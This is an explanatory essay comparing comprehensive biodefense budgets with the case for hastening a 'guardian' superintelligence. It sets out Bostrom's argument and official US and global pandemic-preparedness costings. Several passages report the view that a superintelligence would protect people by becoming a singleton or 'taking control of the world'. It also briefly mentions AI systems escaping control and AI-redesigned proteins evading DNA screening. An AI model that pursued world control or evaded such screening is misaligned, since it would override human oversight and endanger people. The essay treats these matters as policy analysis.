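# The cost of comprehensive biodefense programs compared with racing toward superintelligence

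## The argument for a guardian superintelligence and the cheaper alternative

Biodefense is the work that governments, companies and international bodies do to prevent, detect and survive disease outbreaks, whether natural or caused by people. Superintelligence means an AI system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual field. No such system exists yet, though several companies are trying to build one. Supporters of the guardian argument hold that superintelligence should come early because it could protect humanity from engineered pandemics, which are caused by deliberately designed or modified pathogens. Critics reply that a well-funded package of ordinary biological defenses would give most of that protection for far less money, and without the danger of launching a system that its makers may be unable to control.

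### The guardian argument, step by step

The argument begins with a forecast that smaller groups with less money could make a dangerous pathogen as tools for reading and writing DNA get better and cheaper and knowledge of how pathogens spread accumulates. AI adds to this, although skeptics used to say that a chatbot could tell an attacker nothing that a search engine would not. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a pandemic preparedness nonprofit, called it "a pretty stark qualitative difference" whether a person gets all the information in one answer or has to hunt for the pieces. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience went further in an interview with Wiblin (2026), arguing that AI is already crossing critical thresholds in biological capability.

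In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) set out the reasoning that leads from this danger to a guardian. He first conjectures that unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops, humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. These include dangerous biology, molecular nanotechnology and things nobody has imagined yet. On this view, a ban in one country changes who develops a dangerous technology and when, which may matter a great deal, but it doesn't stop others from developing it.

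Bostrom reasons that a superintelligence would make fewer mistakes than people do and would better recognize when an activity needs precautions, so accidents would become rarer. Deliberate attacks and arms races are harder to stop, and for those he relies on the possibility that the system becomes a "singleton", a single authority that makes the top-level decisions for the whole world, which would end the rivalries that cause them.

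The last step concerns the order in which technologies arrive. Superintelligence would reduce the risks from nanotechnology or synthetic biology, but neither of those would make superintelligence safer. Let *s* be the probability that launching a superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and *b* the probability that dangerous biology causes a catastrophe while the world has no guardian. If superintelligence comes first, the chance of survival is 1 − *s*. If dangerous biology comes first, humanity has to survive both, and the chance is (1 − *b*)(1 − *s*), which is lower for any *b* above zero, even when *s* is large. Bostrom therefore remarks that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence even if it is the riskiest technology of all.

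Bostrom adds that if only the order in which the technologies arrive matters, delaying dangerous biology and AI equally does little harm. The calculation also assumes that launching a superintelligence is equally risky whenever it happens. He gives several reasons to expect the risk to fall over the decades, chiefly that researchers would have longer to work out how to control such a system. Before the book, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) had made the argument with nanotechnology as the danger that a superintelligence might prevent.

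Bostrom (2026), *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives a newer and much shorter version of the argument. It says an aligned system, one that reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, could help avoid war and "counter new bioweapons or other emerging dangers". The paper counts only the interests of people already alive, and on that basis finds that a fairly early launch is often worthwhile even at a high risk of catastrophe. *The perpetual technological cage*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says some launch risk might be tolerable in return for help against other existential threats if all humanity shared the gains, but expects the United States or China to keep them.

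### State risk and transition risk

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. Each day without surgery carries a small chance of a fatal attack. The operation carries a much larger chance of death, but the patient faces it only once. The daily danger is a state risk, which accumulates for as long as the patient, or the world, stays in a vulnerable condition. The danger of the operation is a transition risk, which comes from the step out of that condition (in the 2014 book he calls it a "step risk"). In this analogy, biological defenses are like drugs and diet, which do not cure the disease but lower the daily danger while the patient waits for a better surgeon.

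Only state risk gives a general reason to hurry, as *State vs. step risk* on the EA Forum states explicitly. A transition risk creates no presumption for or against delay. In an interview with the philosopher Toby Ord about his book *The Precipice*, Fitch concluded that societies should address state risks as fast as possible and manage transition risks "as sustainably as possible".

Engineered pandemics look like a state risk, since the danger lasts as long as some people can make such pathogens and others cannot stop them. Launching a superintelligence looks like a transition risk, at least under Bostrom's condition that the takeoff is fast. The tradeoff between the two risks depends on how long the launch is delayed. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research foundation, wants to delay superintelligence to 2040, a wait of 14 years.

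Suppose, for illustration, that launching a superintelligence today would carry a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, that 14 years of safety work would cut that risk to 5 percent, and that a successful launch would end every other danger. Waiting would then be safer than launching today only if the background hazard, the yearly probability of catastrophe from causes other than the AI launch, is below about 0.39 percent. At that level, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 90 percent either way, since 0.95 × (1 − 0.0039)^14 ≈ 0.90.

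In 2014, Bostrom considered an existential catastrophe very unlikely within a decade or so if technology remained at that year's level. He concluded that a ten-year delay would do little harm and might allow valuable preparation. Götting's and Moulange's remarks about biology make that judgment harder to apply in 2026, which strengthens both the argument for a guardian superintelligence and the argument for spending on defenses now.

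### The narrow alternative

A narrow defense protects against one kind of threat, here a biological one, without superintelligence. Examples include screening orders for synthetic DNA, sequencing wastewater for unfamiliar microbes, stockpiling masks, cleaning indoor air and keeping vaccine factories ready. Specialized AI tools also count, such as a model that designs antibodies or one that flags suspicious genetic sequences. The boundary is a little blurred because biologists also use general-purpose chatbots. A usable test is whether the measure would still work if developers never trained a general system more capable than today's. A comprehensive biodefense program combines prevention, detection, protective equipment, medical countermeasures (vaccines, drugs, antibodies and diagnostic tests) and response in one funded package.

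The rival claim is that a comprehensive biodefense program would provide most of the biological protection that a guardian superintelligence promises, sooner, at lower cost and without the risk of launching one. A government could fund the program without changing its AI policy, though the program would weaken one reason to rush toward superintelligence. Defensive research on pathogens can cause laboratory accidents, but these are a familiar problem with familiar precautions.

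In his own chapter, Bostrom recommends the principle behind this claim, differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. He argues that superintelligence should come before other dangerous technologies, but this argument does not cover masks and air filters. They lower the biological danger whichever dangerous technology arrives first, and people can use them without solving the alignment of a superintelligence.

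It also matters how a guardian would protect people. It might invent better countermeasures, but somebody would still have to manufacture and install them, and a biodefense program that builds the factories early gets a head start on that work. Or it might police the world's laboratories. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better*, a 2026 forum post, argues that in the long run a superintelligence would eliminate the biological danger "by taking control of the world". A biodefense program involves no such control, and many people would count that in its favor.

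The same writer also objects that the path to superintelligence is dangerous because AI speeds up biology as a whole. Even if every model refused to help with weapons, general knowledge would advance to the point where a malicious scientist could work out the remaining steps. Compressing a century of progress into a decade would bring that point much closer and leave regulators a fraction of the time to respond. A sudden jump from useful research assistant to all-powerful guardian would shorten the dangerous period, but it would also leave little time to make the guardian safe. The objection is persuasive about the direction of the effect but gives little indication of its size. The writer concedes that AI scientists might be safer than human ones per unit of research.

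Bostrom grants part of this in 2026. He expects that systems close to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across the board) could spread the ability to produce new and more lethal bioweapons, but he sees this as a reason to keep any pause short once such systems exist. The disagreement is about whether the world can still avoid the stage in which AI is capable enough to endanger people but not to protect them. If it can, stopping before that stage is attractive. If that stage has begun, the hazard continues through any pause, and defenses would make a pause tolerable. Bostrom's own reasoning supports this, since he writes that a longer wait could make sense if death rates were about to fall sharply. He has anti-aging medicine in mind, possibly from specialized AI. A fall in pandemic risk would also favor waiting, but less strongly.

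### Comparing the sums

The most common mistake in comparing a biodefense budget with AI investment is to set a multi-year total against a single year's spending. A plan for $100 billion over ten years costs $10 billion a year on average, and only that yearly figure is comparable to one year of a company's capital expenditure (its spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips). The average can still mislead if a program needs most of its money in the first years.

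A government plan or budget requests a sum, the legislature appropriates some part of it, and agencies then spend the money. A company's forecast of next year's investment roughly resembles a request, and only its accounts show what it spent. Budget requests are therefore comparable to corporate forecasts, and government spending to the spending companies report.

Geography also complicates the comparison. A national program mainly protects one country, although early detection of an outbreak helps everyone. The big AI companies raise money and sell services around the world, so their combined investment should be compared with the cost of global defense. Dates complicate the comparison too. The simplest convention is to give each figure in nominal dollars with its year, and to warn readers where the years are far apart. Inflation hardly matters when one sum is fifty times another, but it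 can change which is larger when they differ by a third.

The hardest part of comparing the two costs is that private investors fund data centers, while taxpayers fund most biodefense. Investors expect revenue, mostly from ordinary customers with no interest in a guardian. Biodefense earns little, and money that a company withholds from chips does not become money for masks. A defender of the guardian argument can therefore argue that if investors are paying for superintelligence anyway, the public gets its protector for free. But haste adds to the risk of launching a superintelligence, and that risk does not appear in company accounts. It is best to keep dollars and probabilities of catastrophe separate until someone states a rate for converting one into the other. Economists do state a rate when they calculate net present value, which is benefits minus costs over time, with later years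 discounted to today's value. Their answers depend heavily on the value they put on a life.

Bostrom's book concerns existential catastrophes, whereas a biodefense program would also be useful in a pandemic that killed millions without destroying civilization.

### What biodefense cannot match

A perfect biodefense program would do only the biological part of a guardian's work. Proponents also expect a guardian to prevent wars, cure ordinary diseases and contain AI systems that have escaped control. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom discusses bioweapons briefly, as one danger among several, and gives most weight to the 170,000 people who die every day of disease, aging and other causes. Stockpiling masks would not prevent most of those deaths. He also warns that a pause could prolong exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could have helped to reduce.

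Ord told Fitch that perhaps a tenth of the existential risk of the coming century would disappear if war between great powers could be ruled out. There may also be dangers that nobody has listed. Kenzi Amodei, whose disagreement with Bostrom appears in *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on his book, starts from the fact that we see no alien civilizations. Something seems to stop most planets from producing one that spreads through space, and a runaway AI is a poor candidate because it would itself spread visibly. If the obstacle still lies ahead of us, she reasons, other dangers deserve more weight, including ones nobody is preparing for. The inference is fragile, since the obstacle may lie far in the past, for instance at the origin of life. Still, unknown dangers are a real weakness of narrow defenses. Pathogen-agnostic measures, which work against any pathogen without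 identifying it in advance, cover an unknown germ but do nothing about an unknown kind of threat.

How much this limit matters depends on the biological share of the background hazard. In the invented example, waiting was safer below a hazard of about 0.39 percent a year. Suppose the hazard is 0.6 percent. If 0.4 percentage points of that are biological and a program removes three quarters of them, the hazard drops to 0.3 percent and waiting becomes the safer choice. If only 0.1 points are biological, even a program that removes all of them leaves a hazard of 0.5 percent, and hurrying is still safer.

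## What official biodefense plans would cost

Since COVID-19, several American bodies have estimated the cost of a program to protect people from the next pandemic, whether it comes from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack. Their estimates for the United States alone range from about $6.5 billion to nearly $18 billion a year. They differ partly because they cover different things. Some cover mainly new technology, others add public health staff and laboratories, and one, from a group of agencies, includes money the agencies already receive. Some estimates are also based on more analysis than others, and the roundest is based on the least.

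### The Apollo Program and its $10 billion

The earliest of these plans came from the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a private panel of former officials and lawmakers supported by academia, foundations and industry. Its plans are official only in a loose sense, since no agency has to carry them out. *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (January 2021) recommends that the government develop 15 technologies within the decade. They include a candidate vaccine for at least one virus in each of the 25 families known to infect people, drugs that each work on several viruses, home tests, and cheap machines that can detect unexpected pathogens by reading all the genetic material in a sample. The list also includes better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air, safer laboratories and tools for tracing an engineered germ to its maker.

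The Commission put the cost at about $10 billion a year, in brackets in one sentence of the executive summary. It did not divide that sum among the 15 technologies or give a total, though ten years at that rate would cost $100 billion. It described the sum as the cost of "even the most ambitious program", which suggests the top of a range, but it gave no lower figure.

According to an appendix, the Commission's staff reviewed the literature, interviewed 66 experts and held four online roundtables in September 2020. They analyzed the results using only qualitative methods and did not see classified or otherwise unavailable budget documents. The $10 billion is best read as well-informed people's judgment of the scale of the effort. It is probably the right order of magnitude, since the White House arrived at a similar yearly sum eight months later, although the two groups may well have consulted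 the same experts.

The Commission conceded that technology is only one part of biodefense. Its 2015 *National Blueprint for Biodefense* also covers stronger public health systems, clearer agency responsibilities and faster regulation. The Commission wanted the government to carry out the Blueprint in full alongside the new program, but did not estimate the cost of doing so separately.

Official plans also focus less on deploying technologies widely than on inventing them. The Commission wanted to take most new drugs through Phase 1, the small first trials that mainly test safety, and to run later trials only for diseases already circulating. It proposed improving indoor air through pilot studies in high-risk buildings, then tax credits and grants, and finally regulation. When regulation requires landlords to install filters, the landlords pay for them, and the cost doesn't appear in a biodefense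 budget.

The Commission's April 2022 sequel, *The Athena Agenda*, covers governance as well as the same 15 technologies, and names the government bodies responsible for each. Its executive summary contains no new cost estimate. It repeats the promise that the United States can end pandemics within a decade, which moves the target date from 2030 to 2032.

### The White House plan of 2021

In September 2021, the Biden administration estimated that its pandemic preparedness plan would cost $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years, on top of existing budgets (White House, *American Pandemic Preparedness*, 2021).

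| Line | $ billion | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 24.2 | Candidates for every virus family, factories that can switch products, doses that need no freezer or needle |
| Treatments | 11.8 | Antiviral drugs, large-scale antibody production |
| Diagnostic tests | 5.0 | Cheap tests that laboratories can adapt and deploy quickly |
| Early warning | 3.1 | Sequencing samples from patients and wastewater |
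| Monitoring during an outbreak | 2.3 | Tracking spread and mutations, forecasting |
| US public health system | 6.5 | Staff, laboratories, public communication |
| Global health security | 2.8 | Capacity abroad, lasting international finance |
| Protective equipment | 3.1 | Better masks and other gear, buildings that spread less disease |
| Vital supplies | 2.1 | Refilled stockpiles, secure supply chains |
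| Biosafety and biosecurity | 2.0 | Safer research, deterring and detecting bioweapons |
| Regulation | 1.6 | Faster approval, standing clinical trial networks |
| Management | 0.8 | A central "Mission Control", some international work |
| **Total** | **65.3** | |

Vaccines, treatments and tests together get $41.0 billion, or 63 percent. Protective equipment and cleaner buildings, which would work even against an unidentified germ, get $3.1 billion, less than 5 percent. Even less goes to addressing laboratory accidents and bioweapons. The administration wrote the budget during COVID-19 and designed it for a fast-spreading natural virus that scientists can sequence and vaccinate against. Someone who worries mainly about engineered pandemics might divide the money quite differently.

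The vaccine funding was meant to meet the White House's targets of a tested vaccine within 100 days of recognizing a threat, enough doses for the United States within 130 days and enough for the world within 200. The first COVID-19 vaccines took a record 314 days to design and test. Manufacturing was the harder problem. Pfizer and BioNTech's five plants would have needed about three years to produce 20 billion doses, though a tenfold cut in dose size would have brought that below four months.

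Idle factories cannot simply restart in an emergency, so the planners wanted plants that make ordinary vaccines in normal years and switch to pandemic vaccines when a pandemic starts. Some of the $24.2 billion would therefore have paid for routine vaccines.

The administration's cost estimate excludes what agencies already spend. It also excludes the cost of fixing wider problems in American public health, such as weak data systems and unequal access to care, which the administration said the country would have to address separately. The vaccine and drug goals concern viruses, so defense against a bacterial weapon would fall mostly under the smaller budget lines.

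The planners' $65.3 billion estimate is hard to check. The plan gives a total for each of its 12 lines but no amounts for the three or so tasks described under each. A footnote marks all the estimates as preliminary and subject to further assessment by the agencies. The administration did not publish unit costs, the number of factories or the odds that a given research goal would succeed. Still, readers can see what each line would pay for and dispute it, which they can't do with the Apollo figure.

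The White House defended the sum by comparing it with the $20 billion a year the United States was spending on missile defense and the $170 billion it was spending on preventing terrorism. If a pandemic like COVID-19, which cost the country roughly $16 trillion in lost output, spending, death and illness, came every 20 years, the average loss would be $800 billion a year. A plan costing $6.5 to $9.3 billion a year would then pay for itself if it averted about 1 percent of that loss. The 20-year interval was an assumption, and the White House did not estimate what share of the loss the plan would avert.

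The administration hoped to get the first $15 billion of the $65 billion from a budget bill then before Congress and the rest over the following decade, according to Science's *White House releases $65 billion pandemic preparedness proposal*.

### From $65.3 billion to $88.2 billion

Six months later, the White House requested a larger sum over a shorter period in the president's budget for fiscal year 2023: $88.2 billion over five years, or $17.6 billion a year. This would have been mandatory funding, which a single law provides outside the yearly appropriations bills. Congress did not enact the request.

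The administration divided the request by agency:

- $40 billion for the preparedness office of the health department, which develops and buys medical countermeasures;
- $28 billion for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC);
- $12.1 billion for research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH);
- $6.5 billion for the State Department and the US Agency for International Development;
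- $1.6 billion for the Food and Drug Administration.

The CDC and NIH shares already include $1.8 billion for biosafety and biosecurity. The $40 billion was meant to pay not only for vaccines, drugs and tests but also for masks and other protective gear, detection that works on any pathogen, ventilation, and surfaces that kill microbes.

The two documents group spending differently, so they can be compared only roughly. The 2021 plan included $46.2 billion for vaccines, treatments, tests, protective equipment and supplies. The nearest counterpart in the 2022 plan, funding for the preparedness office and NIH, was $52.1 billion. Early warning, monitoring and public health came to $11.9 billion in 2021, compared with $28 billion for the CDC in 2022. By this comparison, about 70 percent of the $22.9 billion increase went to surveillance and public health, though the CDC share also includes some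 global work and the control of antibiotic resistance.

Most of the jump in the yearly figure comes from a shorter schedule. The 2021 plan would already have cost $13.1 billion a year if spread over five years. The same program can cost $7 billion or $13 billion a year depending only on how quickly it is meant to be finished.

A third federal figure comes from the Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise, a group of agencies that develop and buy countermeasures. According to Center Forward (2024), the group estimated a need of $79.5 billion for 2023 to 2027 and a shortfall of $46.4 billion if Congress kept appropriations flat. That averages $15.9 billion a year, of which $9.3 billion would be new money.

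The official budget from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, breaks down part of this. BARDA, ASPR's arm for advanced development, put its need at $29.5 billion above the 2023 level, and NIH put its own at $8.5 billion. Together, these amounts would account for most of the shortfall.

This budget comes closest to an ordinary cost estimate, because the offices that would sign the contracts each estimated what their programs need. It leaves out ventilation and public health staff, but includes countermeasures against chemical and nuclear emergencies as well as biological ones. Agencies also have a reason to overestimate their own needs.

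Prashant Yadav, a countermeasures expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said in CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* that a federal preparedness budget of this kind lacked a cohesive plan of action. He warned that competing agencies would struggle to set priorities if Congress granted only part of the money.

### The price of protecting the whole world

An American program would leave most of the world's outbreaks to other governments. Three international estimates set out what a wider effort might cost.

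In June 2021 a High Level Independent Panel set up by the G20 group of large economies called for at least $75 billion in additional international public funding over five years, or $15 billion a year, on top of what countries spend on their own health systems. In March 2022 the World Bank and the World Health Organization estimated that pandemic preparedness and response would require a total of $31.1 billion a year. They expected national budgets and existing aid to cover about two thirds of this, leaving roughly $10.5 billion a year to come from new international funding.

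The two figures for new money are closer than they look, since $10.5 billion was a minimum and the panel was also trying to set a political target. Comparing either figure with the American plans requires care. Unlike the $65.3 billion, the $31.1 billion includes money that governments already spend.

The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), an international fund for vaccine development, sought $3.5 billion for 2022 to 2026, about $0.7 billion a year. Its plan centered on the 100 Days Mission, a vaccine target the White House had also adopted. The money would pay for vaccine research and initial manufacturing readiness, but not for vaccinating the world.

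The American request of 2022 would have contributed directly to these international funds, with $4.5 billion to seed a new one at the World Bank and $500 million over five years for CEPI. Spread over five years, the World Bank contribution amounts to $0.9 billion a year, less than a tenth of the gap that the World Bank and WHO had found.

### Three plans from 2026 without a price

Planners returned to the subject in July 2026, this time with AI as their main worry. The Commission's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) makes AI the sixteenth technology priority. The Commission wants investment in AI that spots unusual patterns in disease data, helps design countermeasures, and traces a pathogen to the laboratory it came from. It also wants secure facilities for testing whether new AI models could help an attacker, marks that identify AI-designed sequences, and stricter monitoring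 of companies that make DNA to order.

The Commission did not estimate the cost of any of this or revise the 2021 figure of $10 billion. That figure cannot have covered the new priority, but the Commission expects AI to strengthen the other fifteen priorities, which might make some of them cheaper.

On August 18, Harvard's Belfer Center and the research organization RAND each published a long strategy. Belfer's *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) proposes convincing potential attackers that a biological attack would not spread or gain them anything. Its principal recommendations include several expensive institutions: a trust fund for early warning, a reserve of private laboratories and factories that the government could call on in an emergency, and a national institute with its own computing power and biological data. The executive summary gives no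 dollar amount for any of them.

Another proposal is an industrial policy for drug manufacturing modeled on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that set aside roughly $52 billion for the semiconductor industry. A program close to that size would cost about as much as five years of the Apollo Program.

The Belfer team does give one figure that can be used to start an estimate. Between 2021 and 2024, the federal government put about $500 million into a wastewater monitoring system that covers some 47 percent of the population. At the same cost per person, covering everybody else would take roughly another $560 million. The true figure would be higher, for two reasons the team gives. Existing sites are mostly large city plants, while the remaining population lives in smaller places where each site covers fewer people. The present system also tests only for known pathogens, and sequencing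 everything in a sample costs much more.

Much of the Belfer agenda would barely appear in a federal budget. Mandatory safety tests for AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders impose costs on companies, as the team acknowledges. The tax credits it suggests as compensation would reduce federal revenue without appearing as biodefense spending.

RAND (2026) proposes nine measures designed to back each other up. Three limit access to dangerous information and AI tools, one widens screening of biological supplies and the customers who buy them, three aim to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and rapid response, and two detect misuse as it happens. When lead author Steph Guerra discussed the plan's scope on RAND's podcast, the host described it as events at least ten times the scale of COVID-19. Events of that size are much closer to the danger in the guardian argument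 than the ordinary pandemics that most of the 2021 budget was meant to address.

RAND's summary contains no price either. Homeland Security Newswire's reprint of the main points includes advice to invest early in research, legal clarification, new institutional arrangements and international coordination. Several of the measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone, so part of a purely American budget for them would be wasted.

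The plans with prices all date from 2024 or earlier, and the Apollo Program and the two White House plans treat AI as a side issue at most. The plans that address AI in depth have no published total. Nobody has yet published an itemized budget for defense against AI-enabled pandemics on the scale that RAND considers. The measures that are new in 2026 may be cheap, since screening and monitoring need software and staff more than factories, but this is only a guess based on the kind of work involved.

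### Would $10 billion a year end pandemics?

The Commission promised in 2021 that its program, together with the reforms in its 2015 blueprint, would "effectively end the era of pandemic threats by 2030". It defined this goal reasonably well, saying that outbreaks may be unavoidable but the country could stop them from spreading worldwide. A costing would also need to show why $10 billion a year is enough to reach that goal and $5 billion is not, which the Commission did not do and could not have done with its qualitative method.

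The comparison with the Moon landing makes the promise sound firmer than it is. Kennedy's engineers had one fixed target and could tell on a particular day whether they had reached it. The Commission noted that its program would need many breakthroughs at once. Biological threats change while defenders work. Screening DNA orders had been a standard safeguard for more than two decades when researchers showed in late 2025 that AI tools could redesign dangerous proteins so that most commercial screening programs missed them. The Commission's 2026 update cites that result as a reason for the sixteenth priority.

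Vaccines alone could not deliver the promise even if the whole White House schedule were met. If infections with a new virus doubled every five days and nothing slowed them, they would double 20 times in 100 days, multiplying the first cases by about a million. The country would then have a tested vaccine but would need to wait another 30 days for enough doses. Whether the outbreak became a pandemic would depend on how early somebody noticed it and how well masks, clean air, tests and isolation slowed it in the meantime. Those measures are among the smaller budget lines in the 2021 plan.

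The money could still achieve a good deal. Operation Warp Speed, the American crash program for COVID-19 vaccines, showed that government funding can compress years of progress into months, and several of the 15 technologies existed as working prototypes in 2021. The administration's claims were more modest than the Commission's aspiration to end pandemics. It promised readiness, with deadlines of 100, 130 and 200 days that exercises and real outbreaks can test. The Commission's $10 billion is an estimate of the effort involved, and the Commission did not work out what safety from engineered pandemics would cost.

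### The plans in dollars per year

The figures in the table are not adjusted for inflation and should not be added together. The American rows cover largely the same vaccines, drugs and tests, so a reader who wants the cost of an American program should pick one of them. The global rows overlap with each other and with American foreign contributions. Rows marked "new money" show spending on top of existing budgets, and rows marked "total" include those budgets.

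| Plan | Sum and period | $ billion a year | Counts | Overlaps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Program, Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2021 | Yearly figure only, goal by 2030 | About 10 | Technology; unclear how much is new money | Both White House rows |
| Pandemic plan, White House, 2021 | $65.3 billion over 7 to 10 years | 6.5 to 9.3 | New money | The 2022 request, which covers most of the same goals |
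| Budget request, White House, 2022 | $88.2 billion over 5 years | 17.6 | Mandatory funding on top of yearly appropriations | The 2021 plan; includes $5 billion for the World Bank fund and CEPI |
| Countermeasures need, in Center Forward, 2023–2027 | $79.5 billion over 5 years | 15.9 | Total | Countermeasure parts of both White House rows |
| Shortfall within that need | $46.4 billion over 5 years | 9.3 | New money | Part of the row above |
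| G20 panel, 2021 | $75 billion over 5 years | 15 | New international money | The World Bank and WHO gap; CEPI |
| World Bank and WHO need, 2022 | Yearly figure only | 31.1 | Total, worldwide | All global rows and some national budgets |
| World Bank and WHO gap, 2022 | Yearly figure only | 10.5 | New international money | Part of the row above |
| CEPI plan, 2022–2026 | $3.5 billion over 5 years | 0.7 | Vaccine development | The G20 panel's sum |
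| AI addendum, Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, 2026 | None given | No price | AI for and against biological threats | Adds to the Apollo Program |
| *Deterrence by Resilience*, Sherwood-Randall and colleagues, 2026 | None in the executive summary | No price | Prevention through recovery | Most American rows |
| Defense-in-depth strategy, RAND, 2026 | None in the summary | No price | Nine measures against AI-enabled attack | The AI addendum; early-warning lines |

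## What governments have actually spent and what it bought

The United States has the longest record of funding and building biodefenses. It began spending heavily after someone mailed anthrax spores to news organizations and senators in the autumn of 2001, killing five people. On 10 January 2002 President Bush signed a $2.9 billion bioterrorism bill, including $1.1 billion for preparedness, disease surveillance and hospital capacity. Many of the roughly 2,000 US public health laboratories hired staff, bought equipment and extended their hours, but the surge in their spending was brief, according to *Giants on Clay Feet*, a history of such laboratories.

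### Where the $80 billion figure comes from

Writers on biodefense often say that the United States spent about $80 billion on it between 2001 and 2014. The figure comes from Sell and Watson's *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014* (2013), which totals civilian biodefense funding across nine federal departments and agencies at $78.8 billion. That total includes an estimate for fiscal year 2013 and a $6.7 billion budget request for fiscal year 2014. Without the request, it is $72.1 billion.

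The definition of biodefense affects the total more than the missing year does. Sell and Watson counted a program's full funding if at least one major element of it served biodefense. Their total therefore includes all of the grants that help hospitals cope with any disaster and all basic research on infection and immunity at the National Institutes of Health. Programs that dealt only with deliberate biological threats to civilians received $13.9 billion, less than a fifth of the total. About $5.8 billion of that went to Project BioShield, a federal fund that buys countermeasures with little or no commercial market.

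The yearly average was about $1 billion on the narrow definition and $5.6 billion on the wide one. The wide definition is a fairer match for a comprehensive biodefense program, which would also have to pay for hospitals, laboratories and basic research. But Sell and Watson left out money meant only for pandemic influenza or only for protecting soldiers. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, found that the Defense Department had received about $6 billion for medical countermeasures since 2001, including $4.3 billion for countermeasures against biological agents. The $78.8 billion probably excludes most of that money.

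Later writers dropped the qualifications. *The pharmaceuticalisation of security*, an article on drug stockpiles, describes the sum as $79 billion of civilian biodefense "research", although the total includes vaccine purchases, hospital grants and air sensors. A separate tally by the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, reported in the Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007*, put spending for those years at over $36 billion. Sell and Watson's figures for the same period add up to a similar $35.7 billion, though the two counts differ for individual years. The Center found that only 2 percent of the money went to stopping other countries and terrorists from developing, acquiring or using biological weapons.

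### What the agencies bought

About two thirds of the $78.8 billion went to the health department. By January 2026, its advanced development agency, BARDA, had supported 109 products through Food and Drug Administration approval, licensure or clearance, according to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026). BioShield has invested in 39 countermeasures since 2007, and 27 of them have reached the national stockpile or reserves that suppliers hold for the government.

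With these products, the country is better prepared for smallpox, anthrax and Ebola than it was in 2001. But the 109 also include diagnostic tests, treatments for burns and radiation, and new uses for products already on the market. Few of them would help against a pathogen that nobody has seen before, which is the case the guardian argument is about.

Buyers also prepared for another anthrax attack like the one that had just happened, although anthrax is unlikely to cause a pandemic because it does not normally spread from person to person. Investigators reported in 2021 that nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's budget over the previous decade had gone to one company's anthrax vaccine, whose price had risen by 800 percent since 1998. Meanwhile, funding for general preparedness shrank. For 2014 the president requested 30 percent less for state and local preparedness than the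 government had provided in 2002, and 46 percent less for hospital preparedness than it had provided in 2006.

### BioWatch

In 2003 the US government began placing air samplers in large cities to detect a release of anthrax or a similar agent. It created the program, BioWatch, because doctors often miss such infections until symptoms start, when treatment is less effective and more expensive. Staff collect the filters by hand and laboratories test them, so a warning can come up to 36 hours after the release.

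Sell and Watson put BioWatch's funding at $747 million for fiscal years 2007 to 2014, or between $78 million and $115 million a year, counting the amount requested for 2014. *Biosurveillance*, a review of detection systems, gives a running cost of about $13.7 million a year as of 2005, covering labor, supplies, travel and upkeep. That figure may be lower partly because it includes fewer types of cost. The review describes blanket deployment of sensors like BioWatch's as uneconomic, and recommends field tests of the planned automated version, Generation 3, before any expansion.

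The Department of Homeland Security canceled BioWatch Generation 3 in 2014. The following year Congress's auditors concluded that the department lacked reliable information on what the existing samplers could detect in a real attack, so after more than a decade it could not say how large a release they would miss. Up to then the samplers had raised roughly 150 alarms, all from naturally occurring organisms. The arguments that BioWatch was worthwhile as insurance or that it deterred attacks cannot be tested.

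### Operation Warp Speed

The first Trump administration launched Operation Warp Speed in May 2020 to get a COVID-19 vaccine to Americans within months. It committed roughly $10 billion at the start and about $18 billion by the end of the year, more than three years of average biodefense spending under Sell and Watson's broad definition.

The program backed six vaccine candidates that used three technologies, and paid for manufacturing while the trials were still running. Jeff Coller, a professor of RNA biology at Johns Hopkins University, describes it as industrial mobilization rather than a health program, since the government bought factory capacity before it knew when a workable vaccine would arrive. In Pfizer's deal, however, the government promised $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorized the vaccine, so Pfizer and its partner carried the risk of failure.

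Funding several vaccine candidates made sense even though each was likely to fail. If each had a one in three chance of working, backing six instead of one would raise the chance of at least one success from 33 percent to about 91 percent (1 − (2/3)^6), provided the chances were independent. They weren't quite independent, because all six vaccines targeted the same viral protein, but the different technologies spread much of the remaining risk. American regulators authorized two of the six in December 2020, a third in February 2021 and a fourth in 2022, but never authorized the other two.

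The program fell far short of its goal of 300 million doses by January 2021. By the end of December it had shipped about 12 million doses, and fewer than 3 million Americans had received one. Around 350,000 Americans had already died of COVID-19. The program was still the fastest vaccine program in history, and large numbers of doses followed in spring 2021.

Warp Speed also benefited from past research that its $18 billion cost doesn't include. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses since the 2003 SARS outbreak, and earlier funding had supported development of the mRNA technique used in the first two vaccines. The same money spent on an unfamiliar type of pathogen might have bought much less.

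Warp Speed and BioWatch differed in how much they spent and in how soon anyone could tell whether the money was working. Vaccine trials produce results within months, so Warp Speed's managers could shift their effort toward the candidates that passed. BioWatch had no attack to detect and no realistic test to replace one. The early-warning programs in the official plans could have the same problem, but testers can address it by adding harmless genetic sequences to wastewater and timing how long laboratories take to detect them.

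### The 2021 and 2022 plans in Congress

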